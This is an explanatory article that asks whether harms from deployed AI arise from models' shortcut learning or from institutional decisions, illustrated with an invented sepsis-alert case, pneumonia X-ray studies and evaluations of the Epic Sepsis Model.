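# Whether harms from deployed AI originate in technical shortcuts or in social and institutional factors

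## What does it mean to say that an AI harm has a technical or a social origin?

Organisations use artificial intelligence to rank job applicants, steer cars and warn nurses about patients who are getting worse, and some of these systems have hurt people. Explanations of such harms are broadly of two kinds. Technical explanations concern the model, the part of the system that developers fit to data. The model may have picked up an unreliable cue, or its developers may have had it maximise a number that only partly tracked what they wanted. Institutional explanations concern the organisations around the model, which chose the task, bought the product, acted on its output and decided whether anyone could object. The computer scientists, safety engineers and lawyers who debate these explanations do not always mean the same thing by "origin".

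### A missed patient, in four steps

A hospital buys software to warn its nurses of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill quickly. When the vendor's developers built it, they had to choose a target, the quantity that the model learns to predict. They wanted to use the hour when sepsis began, but hospital charts do not record it. Charts do show when a doctor ordered antibiotics, so the developers used that as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing people care about. This is a sensible choice, but it leaves out patients whose illness doctors did not notice.

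The model then learns to predict the target from training data, here 200,000 old charts from a large teaching hospital. Doctors there order a lactate test, a blood test, when they suspect sepsis, and antibiotics usually follow. So the model learns to rely heavily on whether someone has ordered the test. It does very well on other charts from the same hospital. But it has learned a shortcut, which is a decision rule that scores well on data like the training data but fails when an incidental cue disappears.

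The buyer is a small community hospital with one doctor on duty at night, who orders few lactate tests. The managers have dropped the two-hourly night checks because they trust the software and want to save on staff, and they have told nurses to call the doctor when the score passes a threshold. A 61-year-old woman comes in on a Saturday evening with a fever. Nobody orders a lactate test, her score stays low, and nobody calls the doctor.

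Staff could still correct the error. One nurse thinks the woman looks unwell, but hospital procedure gives her no way to override the score, and when she calls the doctor anyway, he asks what the software shows. Treatment starts nine hours late and the woman dies. The software logs the alerts it issues but not the patients it misses, so the vendor never learns of her case and the next hospital gets the same model.

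The gap between the teaching hospital's charts and the community hospital's nights is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train a model and the data it receives in use. A shift can happen without any change to the model, and routine events can cause one. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* reports shifts when a hospital changed how many of two particular blood tests it ran, but none when two other hospitals moved to a more sensitive version of a third test. The paper's models also worked when moved from academic to community hospitals but not the other way, whereas the model in the invented example failed when moved from a teaching hospital to a community one.

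*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates how a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 would perform on 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, 11 of whom would develop sepsis. Compared with its performance in its own period, the model would miss one more of the 11 and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89. Patient populations can also change quickly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the share of patients setting off sepsis alerts each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first local COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35% over the same weeks, so some of that rise may have occurred because healthier patients stayed at home. The rise is good evidence that the patients changed, but weaker evidence that the alerts got worse.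 *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* recounts that one widely used sepsis alert performed so badly during the pandemic that hospitals had to switch it off.

The alert in the invented case is a deployed system, meaning one that real organisations or users rely on. The same flaw would have killed nobody in a research model or in a product that no hospital had bought. Evidence about deployed systems is harder to find than evidence about research models. Developers build and evaluate most clinical risk models on past records, and how the models perform in live use "remains understudied", according to *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*.

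### The technical and the institutional account

The technical account traces the woman's death to what the model learned or what its developers had it optimise. The strongest case for this account is that she would have received her antibiotics in time if the model had recognised sepsis, even with the same ward, the same nurses and the same rule about calling the doctor. The defect is also present at every hospital that uses the software, so one repair protects patients at all of them, whereas a better night shift protects patients at one.

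*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) supplies much of the vocabulary for this account. It proposes that many failures of deep learning, the method behind most current AI, are symptoms of one underlying problem: networks find rules that pass the usual tests but fail in the real world. The other standard reference, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), studies "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. It sorts accidents by where the design went wrong, and the invented alert fits every category. Its developers gave it the wrong objective, antibiotic orders. A better objective existed, since specialists could have read each chart and judged when sepsis began, but this was too expensive to do 200,000 times. The training data also included too few nights when nobody ordered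 a test.

Neither group claims that models are the source of all AI harms. Geirhos and colleagues link "some—but not all" problems of unfair algorithmic decisions to shortcuts, and Amodei and colleagues say they strongly support work on fairness, economics and policy.

The institutional account traces the death to the incentives, rules, power and practices of the organisations around the model. Every model makes mistakes, and the managers could have known this when they bought the alert, but they removed a working safeguard to save money. On this account, a better model would have missed a different patient, who would have died in the same way because no one on the ward had the authority to overrule the model.

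Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, looked for real incidents that matched several of Amodei and colleagues' categories. They concluded that the reported causes are "hardly ever" a technological malfunction and usually lie in how users and other parties interact with the system. They chose the incidents themselves and there were only a few, so "hardly ever" describes those cases and not how often malfunctions cause harm in general. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reach a similar position from the study of disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Such accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. AUC (also written AUROC) is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and they argue that a system that causes harm is unsafe whatever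 its score. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that designers can build safety only into a whole system, never into a model alone.

Definitions settle some of this disagreement before anyone looks at a case. Kroll and colleagues use "AI system" for the whole deployed arrangement, including procurement, institutional incentives and "political-economic forces". By that definition, every AI harm has a partly social origin, and no evidence could show otherwise. Amodei and colleagues lean the other way by defining accidents as the result of wrong objectives, careless training and other machine-learning errors, which excludes factors such as a hospital's night rota from the start. A useful test has to allow for the possibility of either a technical or a social origin.

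Many researchers attribute AI harms to both technical and social causes. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) says that deployed AI systems "often do not work" and criticises policymakers for debating the ethics of a product without first asking whether it functions. This is a criticism of institutions, but it centres on a technical failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists shortcut learning alongside unclear escalation paths and weak change control, and says organisational conditions help determine whether anyone detects and contains a technical fault. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a model that has passed every validation can still fail in clinical use because staff tire of its alerts or defer to it when their own judgement was right.

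### Three meanings of "originate"

Someone who says the woman's death originated in the model may be talking about the mechanism that produced the wrong output, a factor without which she would have lived, or who should answer for her death. Lawyers have long had the same trouble with the word "cause". An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* distinguishes between using the word to describe a process, to explain an event and to assign responsibility.

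The mechanism is the easiest to investigate. An engineer can take the woman's chart, add a lactate order, change nothing else and run the model again. If the score jumps, the missing order explains the low score. This test reveals a good deal about the software, but it doesn't explain why the hospital had stopped its night checks.

For the second meaning, the usual tool is the but-for test: would the harm still have happened without this factor, if everything else had been the same? The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that the test is appealing because people care whether an act made a difference. In the invented case, the test identifies both a technical and an institutional cause. If the score had been correct, the nurse would have called the doctor and the doctor would have come, and if the two-hourly checks had been in place,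 a nurse would have caught the falling blood pressure before midnight. "Technical or institutional?" is therefore a poor question if it demands a single answer, since one death can depend on both a bad model and a bad rota. The test also doesn't show how much weight to give each cause.

The test also counts too many things as causes. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation*, a president's death depends on the assassin's shot but also on his grandmother having given birth to his mother, and no one would call the grandmother the cause. Likewise, the sepsis death depends on the invention of the computer. Anyone who uses the test has to decide beforehand which factors are worth varying, and a computer scientist and a sociologist will choose different ones.

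The test can also miss real causes. If two huntsmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, the test clears each huntsman because the other's shot would have killed the man anyway. Suppose that the nurses, worn out by false alarms, had muted their pagers that Saturday. The vendor could truthfully say that a perfect model would not have saved the patient, because nobody would have read its score. The hospital could truthfully say that working pagers would not have saved her either, because they would have had no alert to deliver. According to the current Stanford entry, Anglo-American law holds both parties liable when two actions overlap like this but mostly holds neither liable when two omissions do, and a missed alert and a muted pager look more like omissions. When the model and the institution have both failed, repairing one may achieve nothing until someone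 repairs the other, and a trial of either repair alone would wrongly suggest that it was useless.

Who should answer for a harm is a separate question from what caused it. As the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. An employer can be liable for what an employee did, and a person who causes harm without doing anything the law forbids may owe nothing. The vendor's engineer and the family's lawyer could agree on everything in the report on the woman's chart about the lactate test and still disagree about who should pay. The engineer might say the hospital, because the vendor told buyers in the manual to keep their usual checks. The lawyer might say the vendor, for selling the alert to a hospital unlike any in its tests. More data about the model would not settle this, because they disagree about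 duties. Calling a harm an accident doesn't settle who is to blame either. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX incidents accidents and still blame Boeing.

### What depends on the answer

The choice of explanation affects what gets funded and regulated. If the model is at fault, the natural response is to pay for better targets and make vendors test their products at hospitals unlike the ones that supplied the data. If the organisation is at fault, the response is to require deployers to keep the night checks, record the misses and let nurses overrule the score. If neither repair would make the alert safe enough, the remaining option is to forbid that use. Raji and Dobbe allow for something like this when they suggest that some tasks suit machine learning and others are unsafe to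 hand to it.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that talk of accidents tends to stop at the last link in the causal chain, the system that failed. Policy then focuses on that link, through more careful engineers or sturdier algorithms. Earlier links, such as the budget that led the managers to drop the checks, get no attention, although they may be easier to change. A regulator who looks only at budgets and staffing makes the opposite mistake, and will leave the same model running in every other hospital that bought it.

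The party most to blame for a harm can also differ from the party best able to prevent it. The hospital may deserve most of the blame, for example, while the vendor has the cheapest fix. One proposal in legal theory, which the older Stanford entry attributes to Posner, is to hold responsible whoever could have avoided the loss most cheaply. Responsibility would then depend heavily on evidence about which repairs work.

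Deliberate misuse is a further category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists malicious use, such as fraud, blackmail and cyberattacks, separately from malfunctions and from systemic risks like the loss of jobs. If someone had falsified the woman's chart to keep the alert silent, the explanation would start with that person's intention, even if the model had worked as designed and the hospital's rules had been sound. The managers who cut the night checks were careless but intended no harm, so their decision belongs to the institutional account.

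## How do trained models come to rely on shortcuts?

The developers of the invented sepsis alert asked only for good predictions, and a rule based on lactate orders gave good predictions on the data they had. This happens easily partly because many different rules can fit the same data.

### Four classes of decision rule

Geirhos and colleagues use a toy problem in which a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star sits at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The stars are also bigger. Someone could therefore sort the pictures by shape, by position or by counting white pixels. The possible rules fall into four classes, each of which contains the next:

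- All rules, including useless ones. "Call it a star if there is a white pixel" is useless, since every picture has white pixels.
- Rules that fit the training data. Some of these only memorise the training pictures and fail on any others.
- Rules that also work on new pictures of the same kind. Sorting by shape, by position and by pixel count all qualify.
- The intended rule, here sorting by shape, which still works when the stars and moons move or change size.

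A shortcut is a rule that works on new pictures of the same kind as the training pictures but is not the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network on pictures in which position predicted the answer. The network learned to sort by position, and it did no better than guessing on pictures where position no longer predicted the answer.

The usual test could not have revealed this. Developers normally shuffle their data, train on one portion and test on the rest, so the stars sit in the same corners in both portions. Sorting by position then gives the same answers on the test pictures as sorting by shape, and a bigger test set would only measure their shared score more precisely. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, add that shuffling destroys useful information. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in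 another's, the difference is a clue that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow, and pooling the photographs hides that clue.

Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what people want the model to do. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) discusses models that sort birds into waterbirds and landbirds. A model that looks at the background is using a shortcut if the aim is to recognise birds, but if the aim were to recognise habitats, the bird would be the incidental cue. Some cues reflect patterns in the world, while others come from how the data were collected. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so even perfect sampling would preserve that link. If a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, collecting the pictures differently would remove the link.

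### Why training does not favour the intended rule

Developers train most models that classify or predict by empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the rule with the smallest average error on the training data:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $n$ training inputs, such as an X-ray, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $f(x_i)$ is the model's output. The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong that output is, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of rules the model can represent. A rule affects the formula only through its outputs. If sorting by shape and sorting by position give the same output for every training picture, they have the same average loss, so the formula does not rank shape above position.

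Sometimes minimising prediction error favours the wrong cue. Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical example in which a quantity $Y$ has a cause, $X_1$, and an effect, $X_2$. The cause predicts $Y$ with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, while the effect equals $Y$ plus an error of variance 1. The best predictor using both gives the cause a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and the effect a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. If $\sigma^2$ is 10, the effect gets 91% of the weight. These weights are optimal for those data, but the predictor goes wrong once something changes how $Y$ produces $X_2$, whereas a rule that used only the cause would keep working.

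In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a similar case in medicine, where a model for diagnosing skin lesions came to rely on the ink that doctors draw around lesions they think are cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so a model needs to read the ink to get the best possible score. In use, though, the model is supposed to help with the diagnosis before anyone has drawn anything. More photographs of the same kind would not fix this. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that a rule can have the lowest possible average loss on one distribution of data, and perform nearly perfectly there, but still fail on another.

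In other cases the intended rule performs as well as the shortcut, and training can produce either one. D'Amour and colleagues call such a training procedure underspecified. They trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as their random starting weights. The models scored about equally on held-out data but behaved differently on tests of specific requirements, in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. This variation suggests that the data did not force a shortcut on every model; if it had, they should all have failed in much the same way. A developer who trains the same network twice may therefore get two models with about the same test score but different weaknesses.

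### The preference for simple cues

When several cues fit the training data equally well, neural networks tend to use the simplest. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed this with 50,000 training images, each made of a handwritten digit joined to a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car and the other paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The networks used only the digit. Their performance did not change when the researchers swapped in random photographs, but it fell to chance when they swapped in random digits. In another of the paper's datasets, the networks relied on the simple cue even though it could give at most about 95% accuracy and the complex cues could give 100%. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately altered inputs fixed the problem.

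Researchers still dispute why this happens. Training usually uses gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights in small steps that reduce the loss. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes a proof that, in a very small network, successive steps keep strengthening the simple cue while the adjustments for the complex one fluctuate. Once the network has removed most of the loss by using the simple cue, little error remains to drive further learning. Geirhos and colleagues similarly argue that cross-entropy, the most common loss for classification, encourages networks to stop learning once they have found one simple predictor.

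But the same 2026 paper also reports that training methods without gradients tend to find simple solutions. This may be because far more settings of the weights produce a simple rule than a more complex one, about a million times more in one example. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence of this tendency even in networks with random weights, before any training. If that is right, a different training algorithm won't remove it. Architecture also affects which shortcuts a model can learn. A convolutional network could not have sorted the stars and moons by position, because it processes every part of a picture in the same way.

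Shah and colleagues present the wider importance of their result as a conjecture. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias use partly artificial datasets because nobody has a general definition of a "feature". In a real X-ray, for example, it is hard to say which cue is simple. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method that counters the bias by getting networks to use the photograph as well as the digit. According to *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), which feature a network uses depends on both how well the feature predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it from the input.

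### Two hospitals and a misleading score

Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 chest X-rays, 400 of which show pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 1,000, only 50 of which do. A model could label every scan from A as pneumonia without using any information about the lungs. It would correctly identify 400 of the 450 pneumonia cases and wrongly flag 600 of the 1,550 scans without pneumonia.

Pairing every pneumonia scan with every healthy one gives 697,500 pairs. The rule's AUROC is the share of these pairs in which it ranks the pneumonia scan higher, with a tie counting as half. It ranks the pneumonia scan higher in the 380,000 pairs where that scan comes from A and the healthy one from B, and ranks the healthy scan higher in 30,000. The other 287,500 pairs are ties because both scans come from the same hospital. The AUROC is therefore about 0.75, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. Within either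 hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 and the rule is useless to a doctor there.

Empirical risk minimisation would still favour learning this cue. A model that gave every scan the overall pneumonia rate of 22.5% would have an average cross-entropy loss of 0.77 bits. If it could identify the hospital and gave 40% for scans from A and 5% for scans from B, its loss would fall to 0.63 bits without using any information about the patients' lungs.

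Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this problem in real X-rays. They collected 158,323 scans from three American hospital systems. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in the Indiana network. Ranking the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH test scans by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. The networks that Zech and colleagues trained on the images had these AUROCs:

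| Training data | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The network trained on scans from both Mount Sinai and NIH scored no lower in Indiana than it did within either of those hospitals. Its performance seems to drop sharply in Indiana only when compared with its score of 0.931 on the pooled scans, which is misleading because it includes credit for telling the hospitals apart. Within each hospital, the joint network was about as good as the network trained on that hospital alone.

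A network trained to identify which hospital a scan came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH scans. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough by themselves to identify the hospital.

The best evidence that the pneumonia networks exploited this comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied how the pneumonias were divided between the hospitals while keeping the overall rate at 5%. With equal rates at both hospitals, the AUROC was 0.739 on pooled scans and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on pooled scans and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset had only 39 pneumonias, but the jump in the pooled score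 is hard to explain without the hospital cue. No hospital relied on these research models, so the experiment doesn't show whether products in clinical use have the same flaw.

### How to test for a shortcut

Ranking scans by hospital alone is a cue-only baseline. It shows that a model could score well without the intended ability. Geirhos and colleagues mention a similar check in which a program answered questions about a film it had never received as input. They advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score equally well. However, a high baseline score doesn't prove that a particular model uses the cue, and a low score rules out only that cue.

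Editing the cue gives more direct evidence. If an engineer adds a lactate order to a chart, changes nothing else and sees the sepsis score jump, the model uses lactate orders. But someone has to suspect the cue first, and Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026) note in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* that realistic edits take a lot of work and can miss subtler cues. Heatmaps of the most influential parts of an image can suggest where to look, but they can also mislead. Some cues are nearly impossible to edit out. Erasing the metal token from the X-rays would have left the hospital recognisable from most of the rest of the image. Even a clear result shows only that the output depends on the cue, not how often the cue misleads the model in practice.

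Comparing results by subgroup gives a better idea of who might be harmed. Zech and colleagues discuss collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A model could learn to detect the tube, and would then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Scoring patients with and without tubes separately would reveal this, provided the records identify who had a tube and each group has enough patients. However, a gap between groups does not prove that the model relies on a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that gaps can arise even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples are more complex for the model.

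Testing on data from a new site is probably the most familiar check for shortcuts, but people often read too much into a fall in accuracy, which can have other causes. The new hospital may have sicker patients, or its radiologists may label borderline scans differently, and Zech and colleagues point out that such differences can also raise the score. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) traces much of the fall in accuracy on new image datasets to a larger share of confusing images. To attribute a fall to a shortcut, an investigator needs evidence about the cue itself, like that from the experiment with pneumonia rates.

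A good score at a new site doesn't show that a model avoids shortcuts either, because the new site may share the shortcut. Doctors everywhere use chest tubes, so a model that relies on detecting them could score well in every hospital. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, found this problem in models that answer questions by picking out a passage of text. They ranked popular models by accuracy on five outside datasets and, separately, by how much the models relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing words close to those in the question. Two of the outside datasets were worse guides to shortcut reliance than an ordinary test on data like the training data. Choosing the top model on some of the outside datasets could mean choosing one that relied 23% more on shortcuts. This was partly because different datasets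 contained the same shortcuts.

A model can pass all of these tests and still treat people unfairly. If its training labels record biased human decisions, it may reproduce those decisions at every site without relying on any incidental cue. The fault then lies in what the model was trained to predict. This is consistent with the view of Geirhos and colleagues that shortcuts explain only some unfair decisions.

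### What a good average can hide

Earlier comparisons of many models found that those with higher accuracy on familiar data usually had higher accuracy on unfamiliar data too, which suggested that harmful shortcuts were rare. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether this pattern held for every part of the unfamiliar data.

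The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which new examples each model got right. The datasets included chest X-rays, tissue slides, wildlife photographs and online comments. An algorithm then searched the new data for the largest subset on which the relationship reversed, so that models with higher accuracy on data like their training data tended to have lower accuracy on the subset (a correlation below −0.3). These subsets ranged from 6% of the new data, in a collection of sketches, to 75% for the chest X-rays. The researchers confirmed the reversals on models not used in the search.

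Marzyeh Ghassemi, who leads the group, said in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The paper's result is somewhat weaker. Across hundreds or thousands of models, those with better average performance tended to do worse on that portion of the data, but the best model did not have to come last. The percentages are also the largest that a deliberate search could find. On random subsets of the same data, models that were better on average still tended to do better.

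Salaudeen and colleagues also tested whether their subsets were simply made up of difficult examples. On the examples that models most often got wrong, accuracy at the training hospital was almost unrelated to accuracy elsewhere, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. They infer from this that the models use shortcuts, but mostly do not identify the cues. A consistent difference in labelling between hospitals could produce a similar reversal, because the models that had best learned the first hospital's labels would do worst wherever the second hospital labelled differently. In either case, a hospital that buys the model with the highest average accuracy may get one that does worse for a large group of its patients.

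### Whether scale has solved the problem

Larger datasets remove some shortcuts and introduce others. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain why by treating learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. The description has two parts: the rule itself, and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. With $N$ examples, its length is

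$$L(\text{rule}) + N \times D(\text{rule})$$

where $L$ is the number of bits needed to state the rule and $D$ is the average number of extra bits per example that its errors cost. Suppose that recognising an object by shape takes 10,000 more bits to state than recognising it by colour, but saves half a bit per example. Colour gives the shorter description up to 20,000 examples, and shape does after that. More data would therefore push the learner away from the simple shortcut.

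With still more data, however, an even more complicated rule can become worthwhile, such as identifying each image's source and adjusting the answer accordingly. This helps on familiar sources but can fail on a new one. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with misleading colours and source-specific watermarks, and the networks switched between cues in the predicted order. The experiment supports the mechanism, but the digits were partly artificial, so it doesn't show at what point the switches would occur in a real medical dataset.

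Extra data can introduce a shortcut, as it did with the chest X-rays. A network trained on one hospital's scans had no difference between hospitals to exploit, but adding a second hospital's scans created one. The network trained on both hospitals' scans also had the highest score in Indiana, so it may have learned something useful about lungs from the extra scans as well, although Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that the improvement could be due to chance.

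Evidence on larger models is also mixed. Steinmann and colleagues report that models with more capacity than they need can be more prone to shortcuts, because they can memorise the few training examples that contradict a shortcut instead of learning a better rule. *When Data Imbalance Helps* proposes, by contrast, that once a shortcut accounts for most examples, the exceptions dominate further learning and can push a capable model towards the intended rule. Language models still show related failures, and Pathak and colleagues cite evidence that some answers depend on a prompt's format and go wrong when it changes.

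Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models trained on very large collections of images and text, without training them further on the study's datasets. These models did not show the reversal. On the subsets where it had appeared, correlations between accuracy on data resembling the study's training data and accuracy on data that differed from it ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers caution against reading this as evidence of robustness. Both kinds of data may have been equally unfamiliar to these models, or the models may have already trained on them, since many of the datasets are public.

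## Do medical AI products in use rely on shortcuts?

To show that a shortcut like the one in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks has injured patients, researchers would have to find it in software that hospitals use and then connect it to particular injuries. There is no standard scale for how far a study has got towards this, so the four levels below are this reference's own ordering:

1. Research model: the shortcut appears in a model that nobody relies on.
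2. Marketed product: it appears in software on sale, but in an experiment or with staff unable to see the output.
3. System in use: it appears in software whose output reaches the staff treating the patients.
4. Traced harm: particular patients would have escaped injury if the software had not relied on the shortcut.

The levels indicate where a shortcut was found, not how strong the evidence is. A well-designed experiment on a marketed product can be more convincing than a large study of hospital records. Software can also perform badly in use without relying on a shortcut, so poor accuracy alone does not qualify a product for the scale.

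### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

Hundreds of hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, a sepsis alert from the American health-record software company Epic Systems. The first version added up weighted items from a patient's record, including any antibiotics, and turned the total into a score between 0 and 100. It recalculated the score every 20 minutes, and each hospital chose the score at which staff received an alert.

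Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of their own patients and reported an AUROC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study. A later meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites.

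Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from a disagreement about what the model should predict. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. He considered this definition imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. If developers train a model to predict when doctors act, the most useful cues will include whatever doctors do just beforehand.

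Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues looked for signs of this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and calculated the model's performance three times, discarding more of its later predictions each time. The strictest calculation kept only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis and before anyone had ordered fluids, antibiotics, a lactate test or a blood culture.

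| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the definition and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

At 0.47, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. The 0.87 figure is the least informative of the three, because it credits the model for warnings about patients who already had sepsis. The 0.62 figure also overstates the model's performance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, someone had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the definition. If the score rises because of such an order, the alert only repeats what doctors already suspected.

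This is the same kind of shortcut as in the invented sepsis case. Michigan alerted its staff to scores of six or more, so the evidence concerns a system in use.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments where staff received the model's alerts. In 2,253 visits the patient had sepsis and the software issued an alert, but half of those alerts came after the sepsis had begun. In another 3,180 visits the patient had sepsis and the software issued no alert. One would expect late alerts from a score that follows doctors' orders, but also from a model that is merely slow, so the figures show that the alert was of little help without showing why.

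An alert's purpose determines whether its use of doctors' orders is a fault. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish this use from data leakage, in which developers test a model with information that would not have been available at the time. A lactate order is already in the record when the software calculates the score, so the model may legitimately use it. The order is a reasonable input if the hospital wants to know which patients with suspected sepsis are likely to get worse, but it is a shortcut if the hospital wants to identify patients whom nobody suspects yet.

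Administrative data and records of staff activity can carry a lot of information. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models used only these data, with no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes. These models performed nearly as well as published models that used the whole record.

### Why the fall does not measure the shortcut

The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 can't be read as the size of the shortcut, because other things also changed when Kamran and colleagues discarded the later scores. For example, the model had less information. By the time of the first relevant order, the typical sepsis patient's record contained 22 orders for tests and medication, compared with 79 by the time the patient met the definition.

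To allow for this, the researchers built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so some of the fall in Epic's model probably reflects the difficulty of predicting sepsis early.

Epic's model lost 0.15 and the comparison model lost 0.09, but the 0.06 difference is only a rough estimate of the shortcut's contribution. It may be too low, because Yang and colleagues point out that suspicion can also prompt staff to take more measurements, so a model without orders may still pick up some of the doctors' judgement. A doctor may also worry about a patient for an hour before ordering anything. The estimate may instead be too high, because some hospitals order lactate tests as routine screening, and a cut-off at the first test then discards predictions from before anyone was worried.

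The cut-off also changes the comparison between patients. Kamran and colleagues represented each hospitalisation by its highest score. Half of the sepsis patients met the definition within five hours, whereas patients without sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours, and a longer stay allows more chances for a high score. Shortening the sepsis patients' records further could lower their ranking even if the model ignored orders. Yang and colleagues conclude that such differences do not directly measure how much clinical judgement contributed.

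Kamran and colleagues found that Epic's model lost more performance than the comparison model. It also did worse before the first order than before the definition was met, even among patients with similar amounts of data. They did not edit the orders in patients' charts, which would have been a more direct test. The first version therefore probably relied on orders to some extent, but nobody knows how much. The exact amount matters less to the hospital, because the model was no use at Michigan as a warning before doctors acted.

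### Version 2

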